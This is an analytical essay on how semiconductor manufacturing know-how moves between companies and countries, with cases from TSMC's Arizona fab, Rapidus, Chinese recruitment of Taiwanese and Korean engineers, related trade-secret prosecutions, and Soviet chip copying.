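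TSMC's Arizona factory was still under construction in July 2023, when the company announced that production would probably start in 2025 instead of late 2024. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed an "insufficient amount of skilled workers" with the expertise to build a chip factory (Gordon 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). Nikkei Asia had reported in June that TSMC was negotiating visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers, who TSMC said would stay only for a limited time. Arizona's construction unions suspected TSMC of using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour, and complained about safety. The two sides settled in December 2023 with an agreement on training, safety and local hiring.

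Meanwhile, engineers who should have been running production lines supervised builders or worked remotely for Fab 18, which meant joining meetings late at night. Some picked up rubbish. Taiwanese engineers, used to 12-hour days and calls in the middle of the night, told Rest of World that their American colleagues were arrogant and hard to direct. The Americans complained of pointless overtime, public scolding and weekly reports. They also said that managers gave the important tasks to Taiwanese staff, so the Americans still got little practice in Phoenix. TSMC ran English and culture classes for its managers and told them not to shout at people in public. By 2024 the site had about 2,200 employees, around half of them from Taiwan.

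In April 2024, the fab used TSMC's 4 nm process to make its first engineering wafers, which are trial wafers for checking a process. In October, Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American division, told a webinar audience that the yield, or share of usable chips, was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Hawkins (2024) reported this in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push*, citing someone who took part in the webinar. TSMC declined to comment directly on the figure, though its chief executive had already told investors that the yield was "very good".

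TSMC's Arizona site began mass production in the last quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). It made NT$16.14 billion (about $514 million) in profit in 2025, its first full year of production, after losing about $1.25 billion over the previous four years. Profit is weak evidence of know-how because it depends on prices and subsidies as well as yield, and TSMC had asked customers to share the higher cost of making chips outside Taiwan.

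By late 2026 TSMC was expanding quickly in Arizona. Its second fab there should start 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027, and the first tools for the third are due in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). In December, when President Trump was about to break ground on a fifth phase, the total planned investment was $265 billion (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*). TSMC expects the first three phases to create 6,000 direct jobs.

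It is less clear who will fill them. In May 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* relayed a Taiwanese magazine's report that more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan were nearing the end of three-year assignments. TSMC may extend some of the assignments, but it has trouble getting visas for overseas staff. It was still relying on people from Taiwan in 2026, although the site's head of employee communications had said in 2024 that it could not keep doing so, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona struggles to overcome vast differences* reported.

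### Why Arizona was late

Most of the evidence suggests that the Arizona delay had causes that have little to do with running a process, although people often cite it as proof that chipmaking know-how is hard to move.

Liu's complaint in 2023 was about a lack of people to build the factory. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, supports the idea that construction was the bottleneck. TSMC started work there about a year later than in Arizona but opened the fab in February 2024, while the Phoenix building was still unfinished. Kumamoto had strong government support and builders who worked around the clock. It also makes less advanced chips, so the comparison favors Japan. Arizona's complicated regulations probably caused delays too. The market may also have contributed, since Gordon points out that chip sales were weak in 2023 and TSMC had less reason to hurry.

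Tool installation is the part of building a fab that comes closest to process knowledge. Technicians have to connect each tool to its gases, vacuum lines, power and cooling water, align it, and run test wafers until it performs like the same tools in other fabs. Intel found that a length of hose can affect the result. Hawkins reports that TSMC could not find enough staff with these skills in Arizona. A few hundred experienced visitors supplied the missing know-how within months.

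There is much less evidence that running the process caused delays. The fab went from its first engineering wafers to its reported lead over Taiwan in about six months. Yeh Chun-hsien, the head of Taiwan's National Development Council, said in May 2026 that TSMC had told him it was surprised by how smoothly the first fab's trial run went. TSMC knows more than anyone about moving a process to a new fab, and it had presumably expected more trouble.

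Poor management slowed the Americans' learning and drove some of them away. It also can't be fixed quickly. In September 2026, Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, was still describing a gap in talent management abroad (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

### What the yield figure shows

Cassidy's figure is second-hand, and Hawkins names neither the chip nor the Taiwanese fabs in the comparison. The chip matters because the same four-point difference in yield can reflect a large or small difference in defect density. By the Poisson formula, raising yield from 86% to 90% on a 1 cm² chip takes a 30% cut in defect density, while raising it from 41% to 45% on an 8 cm² chip takes only about a 10% cut.

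Arizona also had several advantages. Its building and tools were new, and in October 2024 it was still making early wafers. It had about 2,200 employees, roughly the number of engineers and technicians McKinsey expects at a full-size leading-edge fab, although not all of them did those jobs. Hatch and Mowery found that fabs improve faster when more engineers work on experiments, so a fab with a full staff and few wafers ought to do well. ITRI's factory may have beaten RCA for similar reasons.

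Even allowing generously for all this, the figure is good evidence that a company can move a mature process to another continent and match its home yield within a few years. TSMC's customers can check the figure. The 4 nm process was mature because it refines the 5 nm process, which TSMC had used in volume production since 2020, and its engineers had already found most of the faults.

But TSMC moved the process together with the people who knew it. If Rest of World's interviewees are right that managers kept the important work for Taiwanese staff, the 2024 yield is weak evidence of how much the Americans had learned. The end of the three-year assignments will be a better test. If yields hold up after several hundred of these engineers have gone home, and TSMC doesn't have to keep replacing them from Taiwan, the knowledge has spread to local staff.

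The figure also isn't evidence that Arizona could develop a process by itself, because it has not tried to. TSMC plans a research centre there, but for now new processes come from Taiwan. In December 2025, *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (Sohail, 2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the plant was sending staff to Taiwan again, this time to study 3 nm and 2 nm production. Their experience with 4 nm evidently did not replace this training. So far, each new node seems to need another round of teaching, though later rounds may be shorter, and the engineers now have a working fab to practise in.

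### Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker set up in 2022, has a harder task. It has never made chips in volume, and its process comes from IBM, which made the first 2 nm test chip at its laboratory in Albany, New York, in 2021. Rapidus has about $15 billion in government support, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026).

IBM has a research line and the people who run it, but no factory for Rapidus to copy, because it left volume chipmaking in 2015 when it handed its fabs to GlobalFoundries. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* describes the aim as turning its 2 nm design into production-ready chips, so the two companies are finishing the process as well as transferring it. TSMC's engineers brought to Arizona the knowledge of how to run their process at high volume and good yield, but nobody has that knowledge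 yet for IBM's process.

Rapidus sent engineers to Albany, and the first seven arrived in April 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Step Aside*, which also reports that half of the engineers work on production and most of the rest on transistors. TrendForce (2025) gives the eventual total as 150. DIGITIMES reported in 2023 that Rapidus was looking for people who had developed chips at large Japanese electronics companies between the 1990s and the early 2000s. They would know how a fab works and what it is like when things go wrong. But their experience was many process generations old, and Cabral and Leiblein's results suggest that such knowledge goes out of date quickly.

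Rapidus met its first milestones on time. In April 2025 it began processing wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography at its fab in Hokkaido, and in July it announced that its first 2 nm transistors worked. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025) reports that the company's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not say how many working chips it had made. Rapidus has not published a yield since.

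The next milestone was a working memory cell. Static random-access memory, or SRAM, is the fast memory beside a processor's logic. Chipmakers use it to test a new process because it packs identical cells tightly together and any weakness shows up in the pattern of failures. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, which must match one another closely, and TSMC's usual test array of 256 megabits contains about 1.6 billion transistors. Without spare cells, half of these arrays would work only if no more than about one transistor in 2.3 billion failed, so one good transistor is little evidence that a process is ready.

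In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Rapidus was due to show working SRAM cells by the summer but had not. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) relays the story, which comes from unnamed sources. It acknowledges that it is unclear whether the problem lies in single cells, larger arrays or the yield, yet it puts the SRAM yield at 0%, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Rapidus is also said to be struggling with dust and particles in its clean room, a problem that would have been familiar to ITRI's engineers.

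Tom's Hardware suggests several possible causes, which show how narrow the margins are. In a gate-all-around transistor, current flows through a stack of thin silicon sheets. To make the stack, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away only the silicon-germanium so that the gate can fill the gaps. Etching too briefly leaves residue between the sheets, and etching too long thins or roughens them. Either fault can make transistors that should be identical switch at different voltages. A single test transistor still works when this happens, but a memory cell may not. Nobody outside the company knows whether this is what happened.

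The published dates for TSMC's own 2 nm process show how far behind Rapidus may be:

| Time before mass production | TSMC's 256-megabit SRAM yield at 2 nm |
|---|---|
| About two and a half years (April 2023) | Over 50% |
| About a year and a half (April 2024) | Over 80% |
| About half a year (May 2025) | Over 90% |

Rapidus now aims to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, having earlier said only "2027". In November 2026 that left it 11 to 16 months. If it lacked even a working cell at that point, as Bloomberg's sources claimed, it was well over a year behind where TSMC had been with the same time left before production. To catch up, Rapidus would have to progress much faster than TSMC, which was not slow itself.

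Rapidus denies that it is late. Koike told Reuters in October that preparations were on schedule. After Bloomberg's story, Rapidus repeated its target and refused to discuss technical details, according to 聯合新聞網's *日本晶片國家隊前路坎坷 Rapidus 2奈米技術卡關…上市恐延宕*. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is late until it publishes an SRAM result or a customer receives chips. In July 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that the company had no committed volume customer. Without orders, Rapidus will have fewer wafers to learn from, a problem Samsung also had.

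Rapidus's lack of TSMC's tacit knowledge is probably part of the explanation, but a new transistor design takes any company years, and Rapidus gave itself a very short schedule. Missing it by some months would be ordinary. The company also made the task harder by processing wafers one at a time and moving them through the fab on an unusual grid-based transport system. Its engineers hope this will cut waiting time, but it means they are changing the factory while still learning the process, which Intel's managers had forbidden.

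ITRI's experience suggests that sending learners abroad and bringing them home can be enough to transfer a process. ITRI sent only 19, about an eighth as many as Rapidus sent to Albany, but RCA was already selling chips made with the process it taught. TSMC's process was also in volume production before it went to Arizona. If the Bloomberg report is right, the maturity of the process seems to matter more than the number of people who study it, though this judgement rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways, including how difficult the chips are to make.

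### Elapsed times and people moved

| Transfer | People moved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 0.8 microns, before Copy Exactly | No figure published | About a year to reach equal yields |
| Intel, 0.5 microns, with Copy Exactly | No figure published | Two new factories matched the parent's yield, with no reported lag |
| RCA to ITRI, about 7 microns | 19 Taiwanese engineers trained in the US | About 20 months from licence to opening; yield above RCA's within six more months by one account, "a few years" by another |
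| TSMC, Taiwan to Arizona, 4 nm | About 600 American hires trained in Taiwan; more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers sent to Arizona for three years | About four and a half years from announcement to mass production; about six months from first engineering wafers to a reported lead over Taiwan |
| IBM to Rapidus, 2 nm | 150 Japanese engineers sent to Albany | 27 months from the first arrivals in Albany to working transistors; reportedly no working SRAM 16 months later |

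## Hiring the people who know: Chinese chipmakers and Taiwanese engineers

TSMC wanted its Arizona factory to learn its process, but a company that wants a rival's process without the rival's consent usually tries to hire the people who run it. An engineer who changes employer keeps her manual skill, her judgement and whatever she remembers, including the failed experiments that recipes leave out. Her old employer cannot take these back, though it can sue over documents and sometimes delay her next job. She cannot lawfully take the files, and she leaves behind the tuned tools and the colleagues who understood the neighbouring steps.

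### How many engineers went

The usual figure for semiconductor engineers who have left Taiwan for mainland companies is more than 3,000. It comes from Business Weekly, a Taiwanese magazine, and Nikkei repeated it in December 2019 in *Taiwan loses 3,000 chip engineers to 'Made in China 2025'*. Neither Nikkei nor TechNode, which also covered the story, explains how the magazine counted the engineers. Nikkei checked the figure only with analysts at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, who thought it looked accurate.

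Nikkei described the roughly 3,000 engineers who left as nearly a tenth of Taiwan's roughly 40,000 engineers in chip research and development. The share is 7.5%, and it could be lower because some of those who left may have worked in production. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) repeated the number more cautiously, saying that one report suggested it.

ABS-CBN's *China lures chip talent from Taiwan with fat salaries, perks* reports a lower count from H&L Management Consultants, a Taipei recruitment firm, which estimated in September 2018 that more than 300 senior engineers had moved that year, on top of nearly 1,000 since 2014. Both counts could be right if Business Weekly included more junior staff or started from an earlier year. The evidence supports little more than a range of one thousand to a few thousand, and neither source mentions subtracting people who later returned to Taiwan.

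By McKinsey's staffing estimates, 3,000 engineers could fill the engineering jobs at two or three leading-edge fabs. But China was building many fabs at once, and the projects competed for the same people. Nikkei's sources described pay of two to three times the Taiwanese level, and one engineer's new employer also paid for his child's private school. In 2018 Beijing added tax breaks and research grants for Taiwanese professionals, in a package the Global Taiwan Institute (2026) describes as part of a wider recruitment strategy.

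### SMIC

Richard Chang founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), now China's largest contract chipmaker, after moving to the mainland in 2000. TSMC had bought his Taiwanese company, and Nikkei reports that he brought several hundred employees with him. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003 for taking trade secrets, and SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006. In 2009 a California jury found against SMIC, which agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares.

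In October 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song as co-chief executive. Liang had been a research director at TSMC and then worked for Samsung, until TSMC obtained a Taiwanese court order that kept him away from Samsung to the end of 2015. SMIC's record before and after his arrival looks like this:

| Generation | TSMC starts volume production | SMIC starts volume production |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 |
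| 16 nm (TSMC) or 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 or 2022 |

The last date is approximate because SMIC did not announce its 7 nm process. Analysts found it in 2022 by taking apart a Bitcoin-mining chip, and a year later it appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 phone.

Going by these dates, SMIC stayed about four years behind TSMC. Liang did not obviously close the gap, but keeping pace was an achievement, because each generation is harder than the last and SMIC was losing access to equipment. He also didn't do it alone. In a resignation letter that Chinese media published, he credited more than 2,000 engineers with taking SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in three years. The letter was part of a boardroom quarrel, so he had reason to make the work sound impressive. He had reportedly resigned in December 2020 over the appointment of another TSMC veteran, Chiang Shang-yi, as vice-chairman (Pan,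 *China's No 1 chipmaker SMIC gives ex-TSMC veteran top role*), but he ended up staying.

*China intensifies efforts to poach semiconductor talent from Taiwan, claims report* (Tom's Hardware, April 2026) put SMIC's mass production at 7 nm-class processes, at least two generations behind TSMC. This may be slightly out of date, because in December 2025 TechInsights, which analyses chips by dismantling them, reported a denser SMIC process in a Huawei phone chip, though it was less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process.

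SMIC does not publish its yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. If the chips measure 6 to 7 cm², a 40% yield implies a defect density of 0.13 to 0.15 per cm² under the Poisson formula, not far above what TSMC reported for its 5 nm process in 2020. The true defect density is probably higher. Huawei sells AI chips with some processing cores switched off, so the 40% probably includes chips with defects.

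### HSMC and Quanxin

In August 2020 Nikkei Asia's *China hires over 100 TSMC engineers in push for chip leadership* described two new companies, Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) and Quanxin in Jinan (QXIC). Each had hired more than 50 TSMC veterans and was led by a former TSMC executive. Chiang was HSMC's chief executive before he went to SMIC. HSMC offered some people 2 to 2.5 times their total pay at TSMC. The companies were aiming for 14 nm and 12 nm processes, and HSMC planned to spend 128 billion yuan (about $18 billion) and reach production by 2022.

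Neither HSMC nor QXIC made chips in volume. HSMC was already short of money when Nikkei Asia wrote about it. It had mortgaged its one advanced ASML scanner to a bank, and early in 2021 it told its remaining staff to leave. QXIC wound down around the same time.

A lack of equipment probably did not stop the Chinese projects. TSMC had asked tool makers to pledge not to sell them any tools customised for TSMC, but standard tools were still on sale, and HSMC had obtained a scanner. The engineering managers were as experienced as any newcomer could hope for, but HSMC's investors were a local government and a property developer who, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, did not know how chips are made.

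Fifty veterans would also have been too few, at about 4% of the engineers McKinsey expects in a leading-edge fab. Roger Sheng, an analyst at Gartner, told Nikkei Asia that it was "not that easy just to hire some leaders" and then run an advanced factory. He may well be right, but HSMC is poor evidence for it, because the money ran out before the shortage of engineers could matter. Its collapse shows that well-known recruits do not guarantee funding, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could have made 14 nm chips.

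### From Samsung to CXMT

The best-documented case involves memory chips and recruits from South Korea. ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT, was founded in 2016 and is now China's largest maker of DRAM. Korean courts have convicted several former CXMT employees who had previously worked at Samsung, and the evidence shows in unusual detail what was transferred.

The case centres on a process recipe plan, a document that lists the order of the steps, the tool for each one and the main conditions. Samsung's plan for its 18 nm DRAM had about 600 steps. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports that in September 2016 an engineer named Park allegedly copied it by hand onto 12 pages of notes and smuggled them out. Park worked in process architecture, which covers how the steps fit together. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology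 to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports that Park thought Samsung would easily detect copied files or photographs.

Jeon, another former Samsung employee, planned CXMT's equipment purchases. He denied everything at his first trial but confessed on appeal. 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, reports his account. CXMT's own first attempt at an 18 nm recipe was poor. After Park joined, the company quickly completed a 615-step plan, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. In 2018 CXMT ordered the tools for its full planned capacity at once, for about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1 billion). Jeon testified that no company would do this without a recipe that was sure to work, and that he was "100%" certain the recipe was Samsung's.

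His testimony deserves some caution. He worked on budgets, not the process itself, and inferred the source of the recipe from how the company spent its money. He also gained from confessing, since the appeal court cut his sentence from seven years to five, partly because he had testified in a related case. But prosecutors have other evidence, including photographs of Samsung's plan in a presentation file on a seized server. They also claim that CXMT's materials match Samsung's by 98.2%, but they have not publicly explained what the percentage measures.

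Twelve pages for 600 steps leaves about one line per step, enough for the sequence, the choice of tool and a few settings. *Кража века в мире чипов* (2026) points out that such a plan lacks the transistor and memory cell designs, the masks, and the physical dimensions. CXMT could get some of this by examining Samsung's finished chips, but its engineers had to work out the rest. DIGITIMES reports prosecutors' claim that a later team, also led by a former Samsung executive, reverse-engineered the designs and tested the process. CXMT also had Park to explain his notes.

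Even so, CXMT didn't reach 18 nm until 2023, seven years after Park copied the recipe. It had begun mass-producing DRAM in 2019 with a 22 nm process. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won developing its 18 nm process. *Кража века в мире чипов* estimates that an established company usually needs three to five years to develop a new DRAM process, and a newcomer needs longer. CXMT also had to build a company and a factory in that time, so the comparison doesn't show how many years the notes saved, but a stolen recipe clearly doesn't let a newcomer start production within months.

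Most of the remaining defendants say that they did not know about the stolen plan, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. This difference is crucial in court. If their account is true, it is also the more striking example of how know-how moves, because it means that a group of former employees can rebuild a 600-step process without any documents.

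### What the other court cases show

In July 2025 TSMC told the Taiwanese authorities that someone had been taking secrets about its 2 nm process. The thief was Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC's yield department for the marketing side of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking tools. According to 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), Chen met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes, had them log in to TSMC's database remotely, and photographed the screens with a phone. He got more than ten documents. The information included data on etching equipment for 2 nm chips, according to Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*.

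A court sentenced him to ten years in April 2026. AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) reports that the court found he wanted to help Tokyo Electron win orders from TSMC and to improve his own performance at work. Tokyo Electron was also fined, though it stressed that the court had found no sign of organised involvement by the company.

Chen took information about what Tokyo Electron's customer needed, and the aim was not to make 2 nm chips. Tokyo Electron already had the engineers, laboratories and tools. A few photographs can be valuable to a company that lacks only the facts in them, but they would do much less for HSMC.

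Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports charges over 21 copied documents. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) describes a man who leaked image-sensor secrets while looking for jobs at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. In all of these cases, the evidence was a document or an image.

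Court cases give a biased sample of the knowledge that moves between companies. Prosecutors can prove that someone copied a file, but they can hardly prove that an engineer remembered which cleaning step causes trouble, and in many places remembering it is legal. The trials show that written recipes matter, but not how much they matter compared with what the recruits knew.

### One star or a whole team

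Some recruiters in China seem to have concluded that hiring famous individuals is not enough. In 2019 an industry insider told Nikkei that Chinese companies had begun to hire entire production teams as well as top executives. According to Chinascope's *Huawei Hires TSMC Talents to Build Out Chinese Semiconductor Capabilities*, the Taiwanese journalist Emmy Hu wrote on Facebook in June 2024 that Huawei was aiming to hire 300 middle-ranking and senior TSMC staff at once, because Beijing had realised that hiring one person, such as Liang, led to slower progress.

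According to Hu, Huawei recruited through separate companies that outsiders could not easily connect to it. One of them, SwaySure, hired a star plant manager from TSMC. It claimed to make memory chips, but its interviewers were all Huawei staff and asked only about logic chips, the kind used as processors. Hu's account depends on what people at TSMC told her, and nobody has published the reasoning she attributes to Beijing.

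The claim is plausible because fabs divide knowledge among specialists. An etch engineer knows etching, and only a few people understand how one step disturbs another. TSMC's own practice also supports the claim, since it sent more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan to Arizona even though the process already worked. By comparison, 300 people is a modest number, roughly a quarter of the engineers in a full-size fab.

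Liang's record doesn't really contradict this. He joined a company with running fabs and thousands of engineers, who could try out his ideas the same week. Chiang, who had comparable standing, joined HSMC when its building was unfinished and achieved nothing there. CXMT came closest to hiring a whole team. It recruited development managers, Park, Jeon (for the equipment) and, according to prosecutors, team leaders for eight key processes. It went from founding to mass production in three years, which is good for a newcomer, but it allegedly also had Samsung's recipe.

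Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of hiring from the effect of trade restrictions. The United States put PengXinWei, another company in Hu's account, on its trade blacklist in December 2022 and added SwaySure two years later. If their fabs perform poorly, it will be hard to tell whether they hired the wrong people or could not buy the right machines.

### The EUV prototype

China has also tried to hire people who know how to build chipmaking machines. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which fire lasers at drops of molten tin to make plasma and guide the light it gives off with precise mirrors. Each costs around $250 million, and ASML has never delivered one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025.

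Two people who knew the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Recruiters preferred recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, and signing bonuses started at $420,000 to $700,000. The recruits worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts from older scanners while a camera filmed each desk, and those who succeeded earned a bonus. The filming is weak evidence that the project's managers expect some of the skill to lie in manual technique.

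When Reuters published its report, the machine could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and was many times larger than ASML's, because attempts to match the size had failed. The optics were the weakest part, since ASML buys its mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany and hiring from ASML does not bring the knowledge of how to polish them. A Chinese institute has built a substitute good enough to run the prototype, but it needs much more refinement.

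The government is aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips in 2019. The Chinese team should be faster, since it knows that the design works and has parts to study. But it still has to get from a machine that exposes one good chip to one that runs all day in a factory, which took ASML much of those 18 years.

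### Missing machines or missing knowledge

Export controls make it difficult to use China's slow progress as evidence about tacit knowledge. A Chinese fab may be behind TSMC because its engineers know less or its machines are worse, and usually both are true. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and in 2022 it imposed much broader restrictions on chipmaking technology. Reuters' sources said the controls had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

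Two Chinese memory chipmakers, CXMT and Fujian Jinhua, offer a rough comparison. Jinhua, which China also backed, was to get its process from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. In 2018 the United States charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing technology from the American firm Micron and cut Jinhua off from American equipment. *米中ハイテク摩擦と台湾のジレンマ* (川上, 2019) describes how the project stalled just before mass production. UMC later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. CXMT reached mass production in 2019. Two companies are a tiny sample, but they were of similar age and both allegedly had a rival's secrets, while only CXMT could still buy the equipment it needed.

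SMIC's history gives some evidence that experience matters as well as equipment. It was already about four years behind TSMC at 28 nm, when it could buy most of the equipment it needed, so that gap probably reflects experience more than machines. TSMC's first 7 nm process also did without EUV, exposing the most difficult layers several times with older scanners, and it reached the 0.09 defects per cm² that Cutress reported. So if SMIC's 7 nm yields are as poor as people say, the lack of EUV doesn't fully explain them.

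But the American rules of October 2022 also covered tools other than EUV, and they barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. Tool makers withdrew their field engineers. The controls removed know-how along with equipment, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate.

From 5 nm onward the machines probably matter more. EUV lets TSMC skip some steps that SMIC still has to carry out, and each of those steps can go wrong. A TSMC team with SMIC's tools would probably do better than SMIC, but it would not match TSMC. Knowing how much better would settle the argument, but no public data measure it.

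### Taiwan's countermeasures

Taiwan has tried to make it riskier to leave with secrets and harder to recruit its engineers. In 2013 it introduced prison sentences of up to ten years for leaking company secrets abroad. In 2022 it revised its national security law to protect core technologies. Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* reports that Chen's conviction was the first ruling under the revision. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

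Taiwan also investigates the recruiters. A task force set up in 2020 had looked into more than 100 cases by March 2025, when 180 officers raided 11 companies. Blanchard (2025), in *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*, reports that SMIC was among the suspects, having allegedly hired through a subsidiary in Taiwan that posed as a Samoan company. In April 2026, Taiwan's National Security Bureau was still warning that Chinese companies used front companies to hire engineers and obtain restricted tools.

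It's hard to know whether any of this works. No count covering the years since 2019 has been quoted as widely as Business Weekly's, and a rise in prosecutions could mean more poaching or better policing. The laws are probably best at protecting documents and deterring people who want to keep living in Taiwan. They have less power over people who move away for good, as the Korean case shows. Park has been in China for nearly ten years, and an Interpol notice has not brought him back.

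## Copying without the people: Soviet and East German microelectronics

CXMT had Park to explain his notes. The Soviet Union had much less help of that kind, and spent about 25 years trying to learn chipmaking mostly from the sample chips, documents and machines that its spies and traders brought home. Declassified American papers describe the effort in detail, but the analysts often worked from fragments, and some of the officials who published the papers wanted tighter export controls. Russian engineers who took part remember the effort more favourably.

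### Sarant and Barr

Two American engineers from Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, did help at the start. They fled to Czechoslovakia around 1950, moved to the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s, and ran a small design bureau in Leningrad under the names Filipp Staros and Joseph Berg. In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited the bureau and saw a small control computer and a tiny radio. In August the government ordered that a Centre of Microelectronics be built in a new town near Moscow, soon named Zelenograd.

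Some accounts call the two men the founders of Soviet microelectronics. Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, instead credit Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the electronics industry, who planned the centre and arranged Khrushchev's visit to win his support. They write that Sarant became the centre's deputy director, rarely turned up, and lost the post in 1964. One of the Malasheviches works for Angstrem, a Zelenograd chip factory, so they may prefer a Russian founder. But they point out that Sarant stopped working as an electrical engineer in 1946, before anyone had made a transistor. If so, he brought American engineering habits but had not learned to make chips in America.

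His bureau still helped one of the new institutes by training specialists from it and giving it equipment for depositing thin films, which the institute's director thought had saved two to three years.

### The order to copy

*Chip War* (Miller, 2022) gives the usual account of how copying became policy. Boris Malin, an engineer who had been studying in Pennsylvania, brought home an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits that Texas Instruments sold. Shokin looked at it under a microscope and ordered an exact copy within three months. According to *The Fab visualizations*, the likely reasoning was that copying a working Western chip avoided waiting for Soviet engineers to design an equivalent.

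Three months was far too optimistic. About 25 years later, the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) estimated that Soviet factories still needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and begin pilot production.

Copying nevertheless became normal. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a US government white paper (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), traces most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals. One Soviet processor was a modified Intel 8080A, and its part number, KR580IK80A, kept Intel's digits. Another family of Soviet chips came directly from the Texas Instruments 5400 and 7400 series. It may include the "Texas chip" that Asia Times (2022) describes as a prominent example of Zelenograd's copying.

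"Copy" is slightly misleading, however. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), Soviet engineers adapted American designs to their own manufacturing processes. Malashevich and Malashevich agree, saying that exact copies were impossible because the materials, processes and equipment differed. The designers of Tropa, a 1964 circuit that put separate components on a small plate, had photographs of IBM's circuits but no technical literature, so they had to work out the materials, process and equipment themselves.

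### What a finished chip shows, and what it doesn't

To copy a chip of that period, an engineer dissolves the package in acid and photographs the surface through a microscope. She then etches away the top layer, photographs the one beneath, and repeats this down to the bare silicon. By lining up the photographs, she can find the transistors, trace the wires between them and redraw the circuit. She can measure the thickness of each layer by cutting through another sample and polishing the edge. Chemical analysis shows what the materials are and roughly how deep the dopants go. From this information she can draw a new set of masks.

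She still has no recipe. Dopant atoms, for example, spread through hot silicon to a typical depth L of

L = 2 × √(D₁t₁ + D₂t₂ + …)

Here t₁ is the time the wafer spends in the first hot step, and D₁ is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast the dopant atoms spread at that step's temperature. The other terms stand for later hot steps. This simple version assumes a fairly low concentration of dopant. Boron spreads about ten times faster at 1,100 °C than at 1,000 °C, so one hour at the higher temperature and ten hours at the lower one leave it at about the same depth. A finished chip shows only the total spread, not which steps produced it. The choice still matters in production, because the hotter step may warp the wafer and the longer one occupies a furnace all day.

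Many steps leave no visible trace on the finished chip. The fab has washed away the photoresist, and photographs of the chip don't show how it cleaned the wafer before growing an oxide. In the 1960s, American firms found that tiny amounts of sodium, which can come from human skin, drifted through the oxide and changed the voltage at which transistors switched on. A copyist could match the oxide's thickness and still make unstable transistors, without knowing that contamination was the cause.

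| What the copyist needs | Can she get it from a finished chip? |
|---|---|
| Circuit and layout | Yes, with patience |
| Materials and layer thicknesses | Mostly |
| Order of the steps | Partly, because lower layers usually come first |
| Temperatures, times and gas flows | Only as combinations that would give the same result |
| Purity of the gases and chemicals | Hardly ever |
| Cleaning between steps | Hardly ever |
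| How far a setting can drift before chips fail | No, unless she makes chips and varies it |
| Faults the original fab had to cure | No, because it sold only chips that passed |

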